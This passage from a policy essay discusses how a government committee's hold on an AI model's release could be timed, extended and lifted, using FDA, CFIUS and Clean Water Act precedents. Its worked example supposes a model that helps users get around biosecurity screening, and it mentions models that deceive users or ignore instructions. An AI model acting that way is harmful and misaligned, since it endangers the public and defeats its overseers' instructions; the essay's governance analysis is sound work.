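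A committee could also impose a hold and never properly explain it, leaving the developer to guess what to fix. The FDA has 30 days to send its full explanation of a clinical hold, but waiting that long would use up most of a 45-day AI hold. A three-day deadline would be more useful. Reasons written that fast will sometimes be wrong, so the committee should be able to correct them once without losing the hold.

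### Extensions that both sides want

On day 43, the committee's chair might tell a developer that it can either agree to a one-month extension or be refused that afternoon. Most developers would agree, and the extension would be recorded as voluntary.

The clearest ruling on such agreements concerns dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. Under the Clean Water Act, a state has at most one year to decide whether a federally licensed project meets its water quality requirements. A state that doesn't act in time loses its authority over that application. The dams' owner, PacifiCorp, agreed with both states to withdraw and resubmit its requests every year while they and others negotiated the removal of some of the dams. Each time, it did both in a one-page letter and left the request unchanged.

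This went on for more than a decade. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the letters had never restarted the year and that both states had lost their power over the project. It called their conduct "deliberate and contractual idleness". Such delays weren't unusual. Of the 43 applications before the federal commission that licenses dams, 27 were waiting for a state's decision, four of them for over ten years.

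PacifiCorp and the states had no reason to challenge an arrangement that suited them, so it was left to the Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream and was not a party to the agreement. An AI developer and a committee might also be content to extend a hold indefinitely, perhaps while a few favoured customers used the model. Publishing every extension would at least let outsiders notice.

The court did not decide how different a request must be to count as new. The licensing commission has since repeatedly ruled against states that asked applicants to refile, though it has recognised possible exceptions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC's Clean Water Action Section 401 Waiver Analysis Continues to Evolve* (2021). The EPA's January proposal would bar states from asking applicants to withdraw a request and would keep any extension within one year of the original request, as Sidley's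 *EPA Proposes Changes to Provide More Certainty for Clean Water Act* explains.

For an AI release, the main limit on extensions, pauses and restarts would be a cap on total review time, counted from the first complete filing. The developer could refile once, as a merger buyer can, but the days already used would still count toward the cap. A committee that runs out of time may refuse a model it would have cleared a week later. To avoid that, the rule could allow one agreed extension of seven days within the cap, if the committee publishes the reason.

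### Making a hold harder to lift than to extend

The number of votes needed to lift a hold matters because managers who want it lifted have to persuade only that many members. CFIUS makes caution the easier choice, since one worried member can force the longer investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of whether to undertake an investigation*, the committee can skip that investigation for some sensitive deals only if two senior officials determine that the deal will not harm national security.

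The table below illustrates the choice for a committee of five. It assumes that each member has a 10% chance of wanting more time for a harmless model and a 60% chance for a dangerous one, and that members judge independently.

| Votes needed to extend | Harmless model held longer | Dangerous model held longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 2 | 8% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 68% |

With these numbers, two votes catch most dangerous models without delaying many harmless ones, but a simple majority misses about a third of the dangerous ones. Real members read the same file and hear the same arguments, so their mistakes will overlap and the extra votes will help less than the table suggests.

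If two of the five members can extend a hold, it makes sense to require four to lift it early. Otherwise, a manager could undo the extension the next day by winning over the other three. The four-vote rule would, however, let two stubborn members keep a harmless model back until the cap. Requiring them to write down what they expect to learn from the extra days is a modest safeguard, but it would discourage extensions that have no clear purpose.

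These numbers need to be set before anyone knows which model they will delay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10% on its policy for halting development, because it had made no clear commitment to halt when its controls fell short. The paper recommends that such commitments leave as little discretion as possible at the time of the decision.

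A government committee's clock rules are safest in the statute. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that complex regulations may need 180 days of public comment, and that White House review of a significant final rule can take another 90. Together these steps could take nine months, not counting drafting, and developers now replace their best models faster than that. Congress could exempt the agency from White House review. Agencies can also skip public notice for good cause, and the paper cites a government survey in which a third of rules had done so. But an official who rushes to rewrite the clock rules while a launch is pending is under the same pressure the rules should guard against.

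### One late fault under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer files a model on day 0 and announces its launch for day 15. On day 12, testers find that the model sometimes helps users get around biosecurity screening. On day 13, the developer sends a new version that it believes is fixed.

| Rules | What happens to the new version | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day deemed approval, with no extension | Testers have two days with it | Day 15 |
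| Open-ended hold from day 12 | Testers take as long as they like | Unknown |
| 45-day hold from day 12, with one 30-day extension | Testers have until day 57, or day 87 if the committee extends | Day 87 at the latest |

Under the deemed approval rule, the committee could still refuse on day 14. But its evidence would apply only to the old version, and a refusal would look unreasonable when the developer had just fixed the fault the committee raised. The committee would probably say nothing, and the model would be released to the public without proper testing by anyone outside the company.

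The open-ended hold prevents that, but the developer can't tell customers when the model will be released. Its managers also have a reason to press the committee every day, because the hold could end at any time.

With the 45-day hold, testers might confirm the repair in a week, and four members could vote to lift the hold on day 20. The launch would be five days late. Even if the repair failed, the developer would have known since day 12 that the committee could not delay the model beyond day 87.

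A cap on total time conflicts with restarting the clock for changed versions. If the developer sent another version on day 80, testers would have only a week before the cap. The rules could require a new filing for any version that arrives after the committee has used its extension. The developer could avoid the new wait by keeping the version already under review.

### Letting some customers in

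A partial hold reduces the pressure by giving the developer something to launch. From day 15 in the invented case, the developer could offer the model to 20 security firms and hospitals, much as OpenAI did with its GPT-5.6 preview, while tests continued. The developer would earn some money, and the committee would see how real customers used the model.

The earlier formula can be used to estimate how the preview changes the best length of a hold. Suppose the preview cuts the daily cost of delay from $5 million to $3 million but carries a tenth of the expected loss. The loss that the hold can still prevent falls from $200 million to $180 million, but the best wait rises from 14 days to 10 × ln(180/30), or about 18 days, because each day of delay costs less.

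Previews tend to add customers over time. A company left off the list will complain that its competitor is on it, and the developer will want to add that company too. Adding customers should therefore take the same four votes as lifting the hold. A preview helps when the concern is criminal misuse, because the developer can pick customers who aren't criminals. It is less suitable when the concern is that the model deceives its users or ignores its instructions, because even a careful hospital may be no safer than any other customer.

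### Waiting out the cap

A developer that knows the cap could still file three months early, leave the fault unfixed and launch when the hold expires. This would hurt a company that releases models as quickly as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, because a hold from day 12 to day 87 lasts 75 days, and by then the model might no longer be the company's best. A developer that finishes its models well before launch would lose much less. Still, filing early gives testers a finished model for three months, far longer than they usually get.

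The better rule would cap only the committee's time, at 75 days. Days would count only while the committee had everything on its list, as they do in the second stage of a US merger review. A developer that took 20 days to run a required test would move its latest release date from day 87 to day 107, and one that never ran the test would stay on hold.

Developers would lose the guaranteed end date, which was much of the appeal of a time limit. They would also have to trust the independent official who decides whether an answer is complete.

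Even then, a developer could answer every question and reach the cap without fixing the fault. The committee should therefore send the case, on day 57 when it grants the extension, to whoever can forbid the release. That would give them a month to read the evidence rather than a few hours.
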